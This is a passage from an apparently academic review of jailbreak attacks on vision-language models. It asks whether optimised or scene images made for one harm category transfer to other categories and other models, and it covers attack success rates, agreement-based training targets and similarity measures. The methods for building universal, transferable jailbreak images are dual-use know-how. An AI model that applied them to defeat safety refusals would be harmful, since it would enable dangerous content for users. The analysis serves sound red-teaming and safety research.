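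The results with images are also hard to reconcile with HADES. In Niu and colleagues' test, an image's small advantage on its own class came from the starting picture. The optimised images in HADES all start from a blank picture, so on this evidence they should transfer to every category about equally. The groups Li and colleagues describe are therefore surprising if they swapped the optimised images, but less so if they swapped the scenes, because a scene has visible content that could tie it to a category. The models also differ, which could also explain the disagreement.

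### Shared verbs as an explanation

Neither Li and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues measured how similar their categories were. They saw which images transferred and then named something the requests had in common, which is easy to do for almost any pair of categories. "Creating" and "utilizing", for example, fit most requests for instructions. If those verbs were enough for transfer, images for illegal activity should work on many of the other scenarios.

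The distinction between physical and abstract is not much firmer. Li and colleagues chose all five HADES categories because they relate to visible things, but class two of them as abstract when explaining transfer. An image made for the request to forge a parking permit might be tried with a request for a program that secretly records a flatmate's typing. Both explanations predict success, for nearly opposite reasons, so a success would support them equally. In HADES, the two requests would count as financial crime and privacy violation, which are supposedly alike because they are abstract. In the 13 scenarios, they would count as illegal activity and malware, which are supposedly alike because both involve the practical work of making something.

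Shared keywords could more simply explain the groups in HADES. GPT-4 wrote the keywords for each category, and Li and colleagues describe no step to keep the same verb from appearing under both violence and animal abuse. Requests that share a keyword would have the same written phrase and probably similar scenes. An image that transferred between them would show that the two requests were alike, but would be little evidence about the rest of their categories.

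Groupings made after the fact can also arise by chance. There are ten ways to divide five categories into a group of three and a group of two, and one of them will always fit the data best. Even if Li and colleagues had named their groups in advance, random differences would have made that division the best fit one time in ten. Hao and colleagues single out two of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 scenarios.

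The papers show little agreement, so comparing them does not do much to rule out chance. Both datasets have a category for privacy violation and one for fraud or financial crime. Li and colleagues report strong transfer between them, whereas Hao and colleagues link fraud to legal opinions and do not mention privacy.

### Tests on newer models

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no later study that tested images from each category on requests from the others. Recent studies tend to vary the model instead. *PHANTOM* (2026) applies a fixed set of attacks to a range of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports success rates by category and model. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) also examines transfer between models.

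The 2024 papers also reported no results for the other models they tested when the image and the request came from different categories. Li and colleagues tested only violence, and found that HADES images made with one LLaVA model worked about as well on the others. Hao and colleagues tested MLAI images made with MiniGPT-4 on the commercial models Gemini, ChatGLM and Qwen, using 60 requests from three scenarios. The ASR was 50% to 60% for illegal activity, 40% to 45% for malware and 43% to 48% for physical harm.

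*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) tested transfer between categories, but in language models and without images. It trained models to comply with harmful requests from a single category and evaluated them on 16 categories.

The closest test with images on newer models is in the October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. They used 313 StrongREJECT requests and composite images that combined generated scenes with written parts of the request. They then swapped the scenes between requests and left all the text unchanged, so it is clear what was swapped, which is uncertain in HADES.

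On Qwen3-VL-8B, the ASR was 23.2% when each request had its own scenes. It fell by 11.9 points (95% CI 7.9 to 16.0) when the scenes came from other requests, 84% of which belonged to a different category, and by 8.9 points (95% CI 4.9 to 13.1) when they came from other requests in the same category. The two drops differ by about 3 points, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. For this model, the loss therefore came mainly from using scenes that didn't suit the particular request, rather than from changing category.

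The swap that mostly crossed categories had no significant effect on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma-3-4B or GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The Claude result is hard to interpret because the provider intercepted requests at different rates in different conditions. For the other three models, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 10 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller drop.

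## Images optimised on a few requests and tested on many

Most research on optimised images has not compared categories of harmful content. Researchers usually train one image on a few dozen requests and measure how often it succeeds on requests they held back. An image that succeeds on most of these counts as universal on that model, but its success shows transfer between categories only if the held-back requests cover topics missing from the training set.

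### A reply that belongs to no topic

Adversarial images are usually optimised to make the model reply with a short agreement to help, sometimes followed by a restatement of the request, and rarely to produce a complete harmful answer. The agreement can begin with the same words whether the request is to forge a parking permit or to write a program that secretly records a flatmate's typing. Pixel changes that make this opening more likely for one request may therefore make it more likely for the other.

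A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer that begins with an agreement has two factors. If $a$ is the agreement, $b$ the harmful content that follows, $i$ the image and $t$ the request, then

$$p(a, b \mid i, t) = p(a \mid i, t)\cdot p(b \mid a, i, t)$$

Training on agreements directly raises the first factor. The second factor is the probability that the model writes the harmful content after agreeing, and it can vary with the topic. A model might agree to help with the permit and then explain how to apply for a real one. An image could therefore produce agreement in every category but have very different success rates from one category to another.

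### Training on hateful sentences

In an early study, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised images to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, without using any requests. They then paired the images with 40 requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each request and judged the answers by hand. Two of the categories, disinformation and violence or crime, were outside the topics of the training sentences.

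The table shows their results for an image whose pixels could take any value. The percentages imply how many requests each category contained.

| Category (MiniGPT-4, 2023) | In the training sentences? | Requests | ASR with a harmless picture | ASR with the optimised image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | Yes | 13 | 26.2% | 78.5% | 52.3 |
| Malice towards humanity | Yes | 3 | 20.0% | 63.3% | 43.3 |
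| Disinformation | No | 9 | 48.9% | 91.1% | 42.2 |
| Violence or crime | No | 15 | 50.1% | 84.0% | 33.9 |

Compliance rose more in the two trained categories, but those categories also started from lower rates and so had more room to rise. The image closed 71% of the gap to full compliance for identity attacks and 54% for malice towards humanity, compared with 83% and 68% for the two new categories, disinformation and violence or crime. By that measure, the image was no more effective on the topics it was optimised for. However, the samples are very small, and the model already complied with about half of the requests in the two new categories when the picture was harmless.

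Qi and colleagues explain the image's broad effect by comparing the image to a tuned prompt, an input that adapts a model to a new task without changing its weights. On this view, the 66 sentences are a few examples of a general harmful mode, and the image puts the model into that mode.

In their other results, training on these sentences didn't always have such a broad effect. When the image could differ only slightly from a photograph, the gain was only 10 points on disinformation, compared with about 30 points or more in the other three categories. A string of text optimised on the same sentences raised the ASR by 32.3 points on identity attacks and 20 points on disinformation, but lowered it by 26.1 points on violence or crime.

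In a larger test, the training topic had some influence on what the model wrote. Qi and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 1,225 text openings from a benchmark of toxic language to continue, and used a classifier to label the continuations. With the unrestricted image, the share containing an identity attack rose from 2.7% to 17.4%, and the share containing threats rose from 2.0% to 7.0%. Sexually explicit text, which has little obvious connection to the training sentences, rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. Because the model was continuing texts rather than answering requests, these figures measure the image's effect on what it wrote more than its effect on refusals.

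Later attempts to repeat the attack were less successful. When Hao and colleagues ran it on MiniGPT-4 for comparison with MLAI, the average ASR was 41.56%, against 32.71% for plain text. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, followed the original procedure on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The image lowered the ASR on one set of harmful requests from 18.41% to 0.95%. One possible reason is that an image trained to produce insults makes the model write insults instead of answering, which their judge would not count as a success. Training the image to make the model agree avoids this problem, since agreement fits any request.

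### Training on a mixture of requests

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, built AdvBench-M, which has eight categories, but their main test mixed the categories together. They drew 25 training requests at random, optimised one image to make the model agree to all of them, and tested it on 100 other requests. On MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2, the image succeeded on 88% of the training requests and 92% of the new ones. On MiniGPT-v2, both figures were 92%.

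Optimising for a single request worked less well, with an ASR of about 77%. Niu and colleagues infer that different harmful requests are closely related, so it helps to train on them together. Another possible explanation is that optimisation for one request is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

The 92% may overstate how often the model gave useful harmful content, because an answer that merely repeated or rephrased the harmful request could count as a success. The paper breaks down the results for images made on other models and tested on MiniGPT-v2. The total ASR in that test was 59%, but only 25% of the answers were direct harmful responses and 19% were repetitions.

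In a second experiment, Niu and colleagues trained a separate pattern of pixel changes for each category. They trained each pattern on 25 requests and 10 pictures from its category, then tested it on five new requests and 10 new pictures from the same category.

| Category (2024) | MiniGPT-4, training | MiniGPT-4, new requests and pictures | MiniGPT-v2, training | MiniGPT-v2, new requests and pictures |
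|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs or explosives | 73.6% | 38% | 17.6% | 12% |
| Drugs | 25.6% | 4% | 34.0% | 14% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 9.2% | 0% | 7.6% | 8% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 32.0% | 6% | 8.4% | 8% |
| Physical assault | 46.4% | 18% | 64.0% | 12% |
| Terrorism and societal tensions | 4.8% | 4% | 43.6% | 6% |
| Stock market and economy | 30.4% | 18% | 61.6% | 20% |
| Firearms and ammunition | 39.6% | 4% | 62.4% | 38% |

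No pattern was tested on requests from another category, so these rates fill only the diagonal of a transfer matrix. They are much lower than 92%, but the task was also harder, because the pixel changes had to be small and work on unfamiliar pictures. The difference therefore doesn't show that training on one category works worse than training on a mixture. Bombs were the easiest target on MiniGPT-4 and firearms on MiniGPT-v2, although with five test requests per category, one unusual request can change the order. Self-harm was hard on both models, as it was for the text strings in the nine-class test of May 2024.

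Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, also trained on 25 random AdvBench requests. They tested on three random draws of 100 from the remaining requests and averaged the results. GPT-4 judged the attack successful on 80% of the new requests with LLaVA-7B and 85% with MiniGPT-v2. The attack optimises an image and a string of text together, so these figures don't measure the effect of the image alone.

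They also ran an image-only attack adapted from Qi and colleagues. On the new requests, GPT-4 rated 46% of LLaVA-7B's answers and 66% of MiniGPT-v2's as successes. A simple check for refusal phrases gave 56% and 90%. Roughly a quarter of MiniGPT-v2's answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but did not do what the request asked. By GPT-4's ratings, the attack's success rate was 14 points lower on new requests than on training requests for both models. Averaging over the three draws reduces the effect of chance in the choice of test requests, but not in how the image turned out.

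Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, went furthest in using replies without a topic. Of their 150 training questions, 100 were harmless and 50 were harmful, covering 13 categories. In one version, the chosen reply to every question was the same short agreement. In another, they picked the reply at random from a list of agreements. They tested the images on SafeBench, a benchmark with 23 risk scenarios, and used Llama Guard as the judge.

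| Model (2025) | Question alone | Agreement already written at the start of the answer, no image | Image trained on one agreement | Image trained on varied agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 40.1% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9% | 14.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 16.0% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 45.3% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

The second column of percentages helps to separate the two factors in the formula. The agreement is already written in these tests, so the ASR measures how often the model goes on to give harmful content. An image that worked only by producing the same agreement could not do much better. On Llama and Qwen, the image trained on one agreement scored more than 30 points higher, so it must also have made harmful content more likely after the agreement. The comparison did not include a blank image, so part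 of that effect may come from the presence of any picture.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues give only one rate per model, so it's unclear whether the image worked equally well in all 23 scenarios. The rates also depend on the judge. On a set of attacks supplied with the benchmark, Llama Guard counted 16.07% of Phi's answers as unsafe, while the benchmark's own panel of judges counted 3.83%. For LLaVA, the panel counted more answers as unsafe than Llama Guard did, 38.43% against 28.9%.

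Cui and colleagues trained the image for their attack, UltraBreak, on five requests from each of ten topics in another benchmark, also named SafeBench. For testing, they removed the topics of legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation, leaving 315 new requests in seven topics. They also tested the image on AdvBench and on all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the model they used to make the image, the ASR rose from 18.41% to 81.59% on SafeBench, from 0.38% to 72.69% on AdvBench and from 26.19% to 57.26% on MM-SafetyBench.

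They do not break these rates down by scenario, so it is unclear why the gain on MM-SafetyBench was smaller. The image may have worked less well on topics further from its training requests. But MM-SafetyBench also includes the advice scenarios that Cui and colleagues removed from SafeBench, and responses to those may contain little that a judge would count as harmful.

UltraBreak also adds wording to each request, so the fair base rate for judging the image's effect is the ASR with that wording but without the image. A test without the image, apparently with the added wording kept, gave an ASR of 10.19% on AdvBench for Qwen2-VL-7B, so the image accounts for most of the rise to 72.69%. For LLaVA-1.6, the ASR was 91.15% without the image and 92.88% with it, a difference of less than two points. Measured against the plain requests, which had an ASR of 21.35%, the image would seem to add more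 than 70 points on LLaVA-1.6.

Cui and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring the model's reply during training. An exact-word loss rewards only the specific words of the chosen reply, while their alternative also rewards words with a similar meaning.

| Test requests | Model | Exact-word loss | Meaning-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Qwen2-VL-7B, used in training | 72.38% | 81.59% |
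| SafeBench | Average of four other models | 55.80% | 71.83% |
| AdvBench | Qwen2-VL-7B, used in training | 57.69% | 72.69% |
| AdvBench | Average of four other models | 40.15% | 57.64% |

The meaning-based loss did better both on new requests to the training model and on other models. This fits the finding by Rahmatullaev and colleagues that varied agreements work better than a single one, since both methods tie the image less closely to one wording. However, each version of UltraBreak used a single image, so chance in the optimisation may explain part of the difference. The loss is also based on the meaning of the reply rather than the request, so the result does not show that an image transfers better between harm categories that are close in meaning.

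### New topics or only new wording

Random splits tend to put the same topics in both training and testing. If 25 training requests are drawn at random from AdvBench, there is about a 70% chance that they include at least one of its many bomb-making requests, and 100 test requests will include four or five of them on average. A small category could be missing from the training requests by chance, but neither Niu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report separate results for such cases.

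UltraBreak's training set included five requests for every topic in the SafeBench test. The requests in AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench come from different sources, but many of their topics are similar to those in the training set. Some of the 23 scenarios that Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested may have had no counterpart among their 13 training categories, but they report only one rate per model, so the image's results on those scenarios can't be separated out.

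The best evidence for transfer to new topics therefore comes from two older experiments, both on versions of MiniGPT-4. Qi and colleagues tested 24 requests in the two untrained categories. In the nine-class test of May 2024, images worked nearly as well on other classes as on their own.

A high ASR for an image trained on a mixture is compatible with the HADES and MLAI heat maps, in which some pairs of categories stood out. An image trained on every category has no single source category, so it has no row in a transfer matrix. Its high ASR shows that one image can work on many categories, but not that an image trained on one category would work on the others.

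Leaving out one category at a time would test transfer between categories more directly. For each category, an experimenter would train one set of images on requests from all categories and another on the same number of requests from all the other categories, then test both sets on the same requests from the omitted category. If their ASRs were close, training on the category itself would add little. If the gap were large for some categories and small for others, the experimenter could check whether the categories with small gaps were those with a semantically similar category in the training set.

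### The same image on another model

Images that work on many requests usually fail on other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked more than 40 open models. They trained images on three sets of harmful requests and answers, one of which covered 51 topics, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the models' answers were. Every image worked on the model it was trained against, and the images also worked on requests held back from training. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the original. An image trained on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

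Transfer improved only between models that were almost the same. Schaeffer and colleagues built several models from identical parts and trained some on additional data. An image made with the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with a score of about 87.5% on the first model itself. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the version after three passes, which scored about 30% without an attack.

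Rahmatullaev and colleagues found much the same with newer models. They trained images on three of their four models and tested them on the fourth. With varied agreements as the training targets, the ASR was 2.1% on Phi, 5.0% on Llama and 2.1% on Qwen, all close to the rates for the question alone. On LLaVA it rose from 18.5% to 32.2%, but LLaVA was already the least likely of the four to refuse.

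Some earlier papers reported more success, partly because they measured a different outcome. Qi and colleagues found that images made with MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. They reported the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and they measured toxic language rather than useful answers to harmful requests. Niu and colleagues reported an ASR of 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 when they combined two images, and the two images averaged 42%. They gave no base rate for that model, so it is unclear how much the images added.

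Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for the failures. In their October 2025 paper, they distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of input $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same function, but its representations are $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Any change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation has different effects:

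$$\text{first network: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second network: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero, and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ in $H$ dimensions. Many language models with seven billion parameters have 4,096 dimensions, which makes the typical size roughly 1%. The second effect is as likely to reduce the harm as to increase it.

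Gupta and colleagues treat text as the true input of a multimodal model and an image as something closer to $\delta$, because the projection feeds the image to the language model as continuous vectors. In this simple picture, a new request changes $\phi(x)$ but leaves $w \cdot \delta$ unchanged, so changing the category reduces the attack's success much less than changing the model does.

Their experiments support the distinction. Text strings optimised on two multimodal models worked on some of 14 others, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Sequences of continuous vectors optimised on one language model mostly had no effect when added to the input of another. They also report image attacks that transferred between models whose representations were closely aligned after the projection, which agrees with the partial transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues saw between near-identical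 models.

UltraBreak shows that some transfer between models is possible. Its image, made only with Qwen2-VL-7B, raised the ASR on AdvBench from 0% to 35.77% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.12% to 30% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Without the image, the added wording barely raised the rate on either model. Removing the restrictions that Cui and colleagues place on the image raised the ASR on SafeBench to 89.84% on Qwen2-VL-7B, but lowered it from 60.32% to 27.30% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An image can therefore work for more requests on one model while transferring less well to others.

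The restrictions also produced letter-like shapes in the image. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes help because many models learn to read text in pictures. If so, the image works partly through content that different models recognise in the same way, as a scene image does, and Gupta and colleagues' account would apply to it less strictly.

The effect was smaller on commercial models. On a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38.78% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. In a separate test on larger models, it rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difference in size between these models and the one used to make the image. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved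 when the model used to make the image was larger or the target model was smaller.

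## Measuring semantic similarity and testing whether it predicts transfer

Li et al. and Hao et al. pointed to similarities in meaning only after seeing which images had transferred. A fair test needs a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Several measures are possible, and they would sometimes differ on which categories are close.

### Candidate measures

The simplest measure counts shared words. An experimenter lists the verbs in each category's requests, then divides the number of verbs on both lists by the number on at least one. The same calculation works for objects. It would quantify the explanations in the two papers, but the result depends heavily on wording. A request to make a fake parking permit shares a verb with a request to make a program that secretly records a flatmate's typing. If "make" is changed to "forge" in the first request and "write" in the second, they no longer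 share a verb, although each request still means the same thing.

Sentence embeddings depend less on the exact words. An embedding model turns each request into a vector, and its training gives sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For categories $a$ and $b$, the mean cosine over all pairs of requests is

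$$S_{ab} = \frac{1}{N_a N_b}\sum_{k,l} u_k \cdot v_l = \bar{u}\cdot\bar{v} = \|\bar{u}\|\,\|\bar{v}\|\cos(\bar{u},\bar{v})$$

where $u_k$ and $v_l$ are the embeddings of the requests, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ are their averages, the centres of the two categories. An average of vectors is short when they point in many directions, so a varied category gets a low score with every other category. Suppose the centres of illegal activity and malware have a cosine of 0.8, but their lengths are 0.6 and 0.9 because illegal activity is more varied. The mean cosine is then only 0.43. Comparing the centres alone avoids this effect, but hides the fact that some illegal activity requests, such as those about hacking, are much closer to malware than others.

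An image-text model such as CLIP represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space, so it can compare an image directly with the requests it accompanies. Li and colleagues used CLIP to choose one of five search results as the photograph for each keyword. CLIP's similarity score could also measure how well an illegal activity image fits malware requests, which might differ from how well a malware image fits illegal activity requests. This approach suits scene images, but the topic of an optimised image is better judged from the requests or replies used to make it.

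Experimenters can also measure semantic similarity from the model's activations, but the result depends on which part of the activations they compare. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which studied language models without images, identified one direction in the activations for how harmful a request is and another for whether the model refuses it. For a category covering hate, harassment and violence, the harmfulness direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

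Chance variation within a category limits what such figures can show. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated each category's refusal direction several times from small samples of text requests. Estimates for the same category typically had cosines of at least 0.95 with each other, and estimates for different categories were consistently further apart. If the same holds for the models in the 2025 study, a cosine of 0.89 reflects a small but real difference.

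A direction from one category can also be tested on another. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) did this with a defence for LLaVA-1.5-7B, based on the direction that separates successful attacks from refused ones. When the direction was estimated only from self-harm, the ASR on HADES was 3.8% for animal abuse, 13.0% for violence, 13.1% for privacy violation and 24.6% for financial crime. The lowest and highest rates fit the groups that Li and colleagues describe, but the nearly equal rates for violence and privacy do not. The rates also depend on how easy each category is to attack without the defence, so they are only a rough guide to similarity.

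The next table shows what each measure would probably give for illegal activity, malware and sexual content. These are predictions based on how the measures work, not measurements.

| Measure | Illegal activity and malware | Sexual content and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shared verbs | High, since both involve making or using things | Moderate, if the requests are to create something |
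| Shared objects | Low, except for computer crime | Low |
| Sentence embeddings | High for hacking, low for theft or smuggling | Low |
| Image-text similarity | High if both images show someone at a computer | Low |
| Harmfulness direction | Moderate | Moderate or low |
| Refusal direction | High | High |

Most of these measures predict more transfer between illegal activity and malware than between either of them and sexual content, but the refusal direction predicts similar transfer for all three pairs. If adversarial images made for sexual content worked well on malware, that would count against similarity of topic as a predictor of transfer but be compatible with similarity in how the model refuses.

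### Why category names are a poor substitute

The same category name can cover very different requests, so comparing names is an easy but unreliable way to judge similarity. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sorted 2,622 text requests into 11 harmful categories and one harmless one. To avoid very small categories, they merged self-harm and cyberbullying into hate speech, and animal abuse and weapons into violence. They also put malware in a category for computer intrusion.

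Under these choices, the link between self-harm and violence in the HADES result would become a link between hate speech and violence. The link between violence and animal abuse would disappear because both would belong to the same category.

A single dataset can also put similar requests in different categories. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 text requests in seven categories. The hacking category includes a request for an app that tracks people's location without their consent, while the violence category includes a request about stalking someone by phone. Both could count as privacy violation in MM-SafetyBench. A request's embedding does not depend on its category, so it is safer to calculate similarity from the requests themselves.

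### The Mantel test

Once the similarity measure is fixed, the experimenter can correlate it with retained gain, which is the effect one category's image has on a second category, as a share of the effect of the second category's own image. Thirteen categories form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. Each pair has two retained gains, one for each direction of transfer, and the experimenter can average them if the similarity measure is symmetric.

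The 78 pairs are not independent, because each category appears in 12 of them and one weak set of images can lower transfer in all 12. An ordinary significance test would ignore this dependence, but the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967 in a paper on disease clustering, allows for it. The test leaves the similarity matrix unchanged and shuffles the category names in the transfer matrix, so that each category's row and column move together. After each shuffle, the experimenter recalculates the correlation. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original one, that give a correlation at least as high as the observed one.

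For HADES, the test can be worked out by hand. Its five categories form ten pairs, of which four lie within the groups that Li and colleagues describe and six lie between them. Suppose that a similarity measure divides the categories into exactly these groups, and that every pair within a group has a higher retained gain than every pair between groups. There are 5! = 120 ways to relabel five categories, and 3! × 2! = 12 of them leave the groups unchanged. The p-value is therefore

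$$p = \frac{3!\,2!}{5!} = \frac{12}{120} = 0.1$$

Even a perfect match therefore misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Shuffling the ten pairs as if they were independent would give a misleading p-value of 1 in 210.

A measure that gives every pair a different score could reach a lower p-value with the same five categories. If only the original labelling gave the highest correlation, the p-value would be 1/120, or about 0.008. For a division into two groups, seven categories would be enough, since a perfect split into four and three arises by chance in one of 35 relabellings. With only illegal activity, malware and sexual content, there are three pairs, and the most similar pair would show the most transfer by chance one time in three.

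With 13 categories there are about 6.2 billion relabellings, so the experimenter tests a random sample of them. Even 78 pairs of categories can provide very little evidence. Suppose that pornography is far in meaning from the other 12 categories and transfers poorly to and from all of them, while the remaining 66 pairs are equally similar in meaning and transfer equally well. The correlation is perfect, but one relabelling in 13 leaves pornography in the same place, so the p-value is 0.077. Shuffling the 78 pairs independently would reproduce the pattern about once in 43 trillion attempts.

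Weak images and a difficult target would also produce this pattern. To rule that out, the experimenter can first subtract the row and column effects from the transfer matrix. For $n$ categories, averaging the two directions of transfer between each pair and subtracting one effect per category leaves $n(n-3)/2$ independent values. That gives 65 values for 13 categories, 5 for five categories and none for three. The subtraction would completely remove the pornography pattern.

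The two links that Hao and colleagues report, illegal activity with malware and fraud with legal opinions, would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted them. There are 78 × 55 / 2 = 2,145 ways to choose two pairs from 13 categories without using any category twice. A similarity measure fixed in advance would have had a 1 in 2,145 chance of picking exactly these two pairs by luck. Hao and colleagues had no such measure, so this figure doesn't apply to their finding.

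Trying several measures and reporting the best one raises the risk of a false result. With four independent measures and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one appears significant by luck is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. To account for this, an experimenter can record the highest of the four correlations after each relabelling and compare the highest observed correlation with these recorded values.

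Noise has the opposite effect and can hide a real link. If sampling error accounts for half the variation in retained gain between pairs, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 0.42$. A low correlation in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that similarity has no effect.

### Similarity between requests in text attacks

The largest direct test of similarity and transfer uses text-only attacks on language models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied suffixes, short nonsensical strings added to the end of a request. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. A language model judged the answers, and a research assistant checked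 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

Ball and colleagues worked with individual requests, so they did not need a Mantel test. They used a logistic mixed model with offsets for easy targets and strong suffixes. With those accounted for, they could test whether a suffix works better on requests that resemble the one it was made for.

They measured similarity with sentence embeddings and, separately, with the attacked model's activations. They also measured how far each suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction, defined here as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1.25 means the odds of success are 25% higher when the measured quantity rises by one standard deviation.

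| Model (text attacks, 2025) | Similarity by sentence embeddings | Similarity by the model's activations | Movement away from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.25 | 1.92 | 13.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.04 | 1.06 | 17.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.21 | 1.86 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.17 | 1.31 | 3.6 |

Similar requests shared successful suffixes more often, but the effect was small. Similarity measured by sentence embeddings explained at most 0.6% of the variation in success, and similarity measured by activations explained at most 4.8%. With the offsets included, the statistical models explained 61% to 79%, so success depended much more on the suffix and the target than on how similar the two requests were.

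Transfer success can differ noticeably between very similar and very dissimilar pairs of requests even if similarity explains only a small share of the overall variation. For Qwen, the odds of success are about 2.5 times as high for a pair whose embedding similarity is two standard deviations above average as for a pair two below. If the suffix has a 20% chance of working on the less similar request, it has about a 38% chance on the more similar one.

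The larger effect of activation similarity may partly reflect how the model refuses rather than what the requests mean, because Ball and colleagues took the activations from the same layer as the refusal direction. When they added refusal-related measures to the statistical model, the similarity coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.25 on Qwen but stayed at 0.62 on Llama 2. Refusal may therefore explain much of the effect on Qwen but not on Llama 2.

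Attackers adjust both suffixes and optimised images to make the model comply, and neither needs to show a recognisable topic. The weak effect of similarity therefore fits the almost complete transfer of optimised images that Niu, Sun and colleagues found on MiniGPT-4, but it is less relevant to scene images. Ball and colleagues also compared requests rather than categories, and averaging over many requests could make a weak link easier to see.

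Two other studies of text attacks measured transfer between models rather than between categories of harm. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that attacks transferred better between models with similar internal representations, but it did not compare the meanings of the requests. Cai and colleagues found that attacks made on large models transferred to small ones most often for requests about hacking and violence, and less often for fraud, drugs and cyberbullying. Each request stayed the same across models, so these differences show which categories were easier targets, but not which categories attacks transfer between.

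### What the behavioural geometry of models measures

In May 2026, Helm and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the meaning of harm categories and the behaviour of models. They sent text requests to 82 models from 24 providers and turned the answers into embeddings. For each category, they used the answers to 70 requests to calculate the distance between each pair of models, producing a kind of map on which models that answer alike are close together.

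They then measured two distances between each pair of categories. The semantic distance was the cosine distance between the centres of their request embeddings. The behavioural distance was the difference between their maps of the models, after rescaling. Over the 55 pairs of 11 harmful categories, the Mantel correlation between these distances was 0.649, so categories with similar requests tended to separate the models in similar ways. Some correlation is expected, because models that answer one set of questions differently will probably also differ on nearly identical questions.

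Helm and colleagues also used each category's map to predict a model's ASRs on the other categories, by averaging the ASRs of the five nearest models on the map. Adult content gave the lowest typical error, and computer intrusion, which includes malware, was the worst predictor. Harmless requests predicted ASRs about as well as the median harmful category. They conclude that the maps capture a model's general behaviour more than its weaknesses in particular categories.

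Helm and colleagues made these predictions without testing whether an attack made for one category works on another. If half of the models were strict about everything and the other half were lenient about everything, each model's answers to adult content requests would show which half it belonged to and so predict its ASR on malware. An adversarial image made for adult content could still have no effect on malware requests in any of the models. The success of adult content as a predictor is therefore compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that pornography images transferred least.

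The same statistical method would work for images if a matrix of retained gains replaced the behavioural distances. The correlation would show whether, within a single model, images made for one category work better on categories with similar requests.

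## Controlled tests of how far the image must match the request

A scene image made for one harm category may fail on another because it no longer fits the category, or only because it no longer fits the particular request. Swapping images between categories removes both kinds of fit at once. To separate them, an experiment has to vary how closely an image's visible content matches the request it accompanies (image-request relatedness) and keep everything else the same. Two papers from 2024 compared blank, unrelated and matching images but did not keep everything else the same. A study from October 2026 came much closer to doing so.

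### Blank, unrelated and matching images

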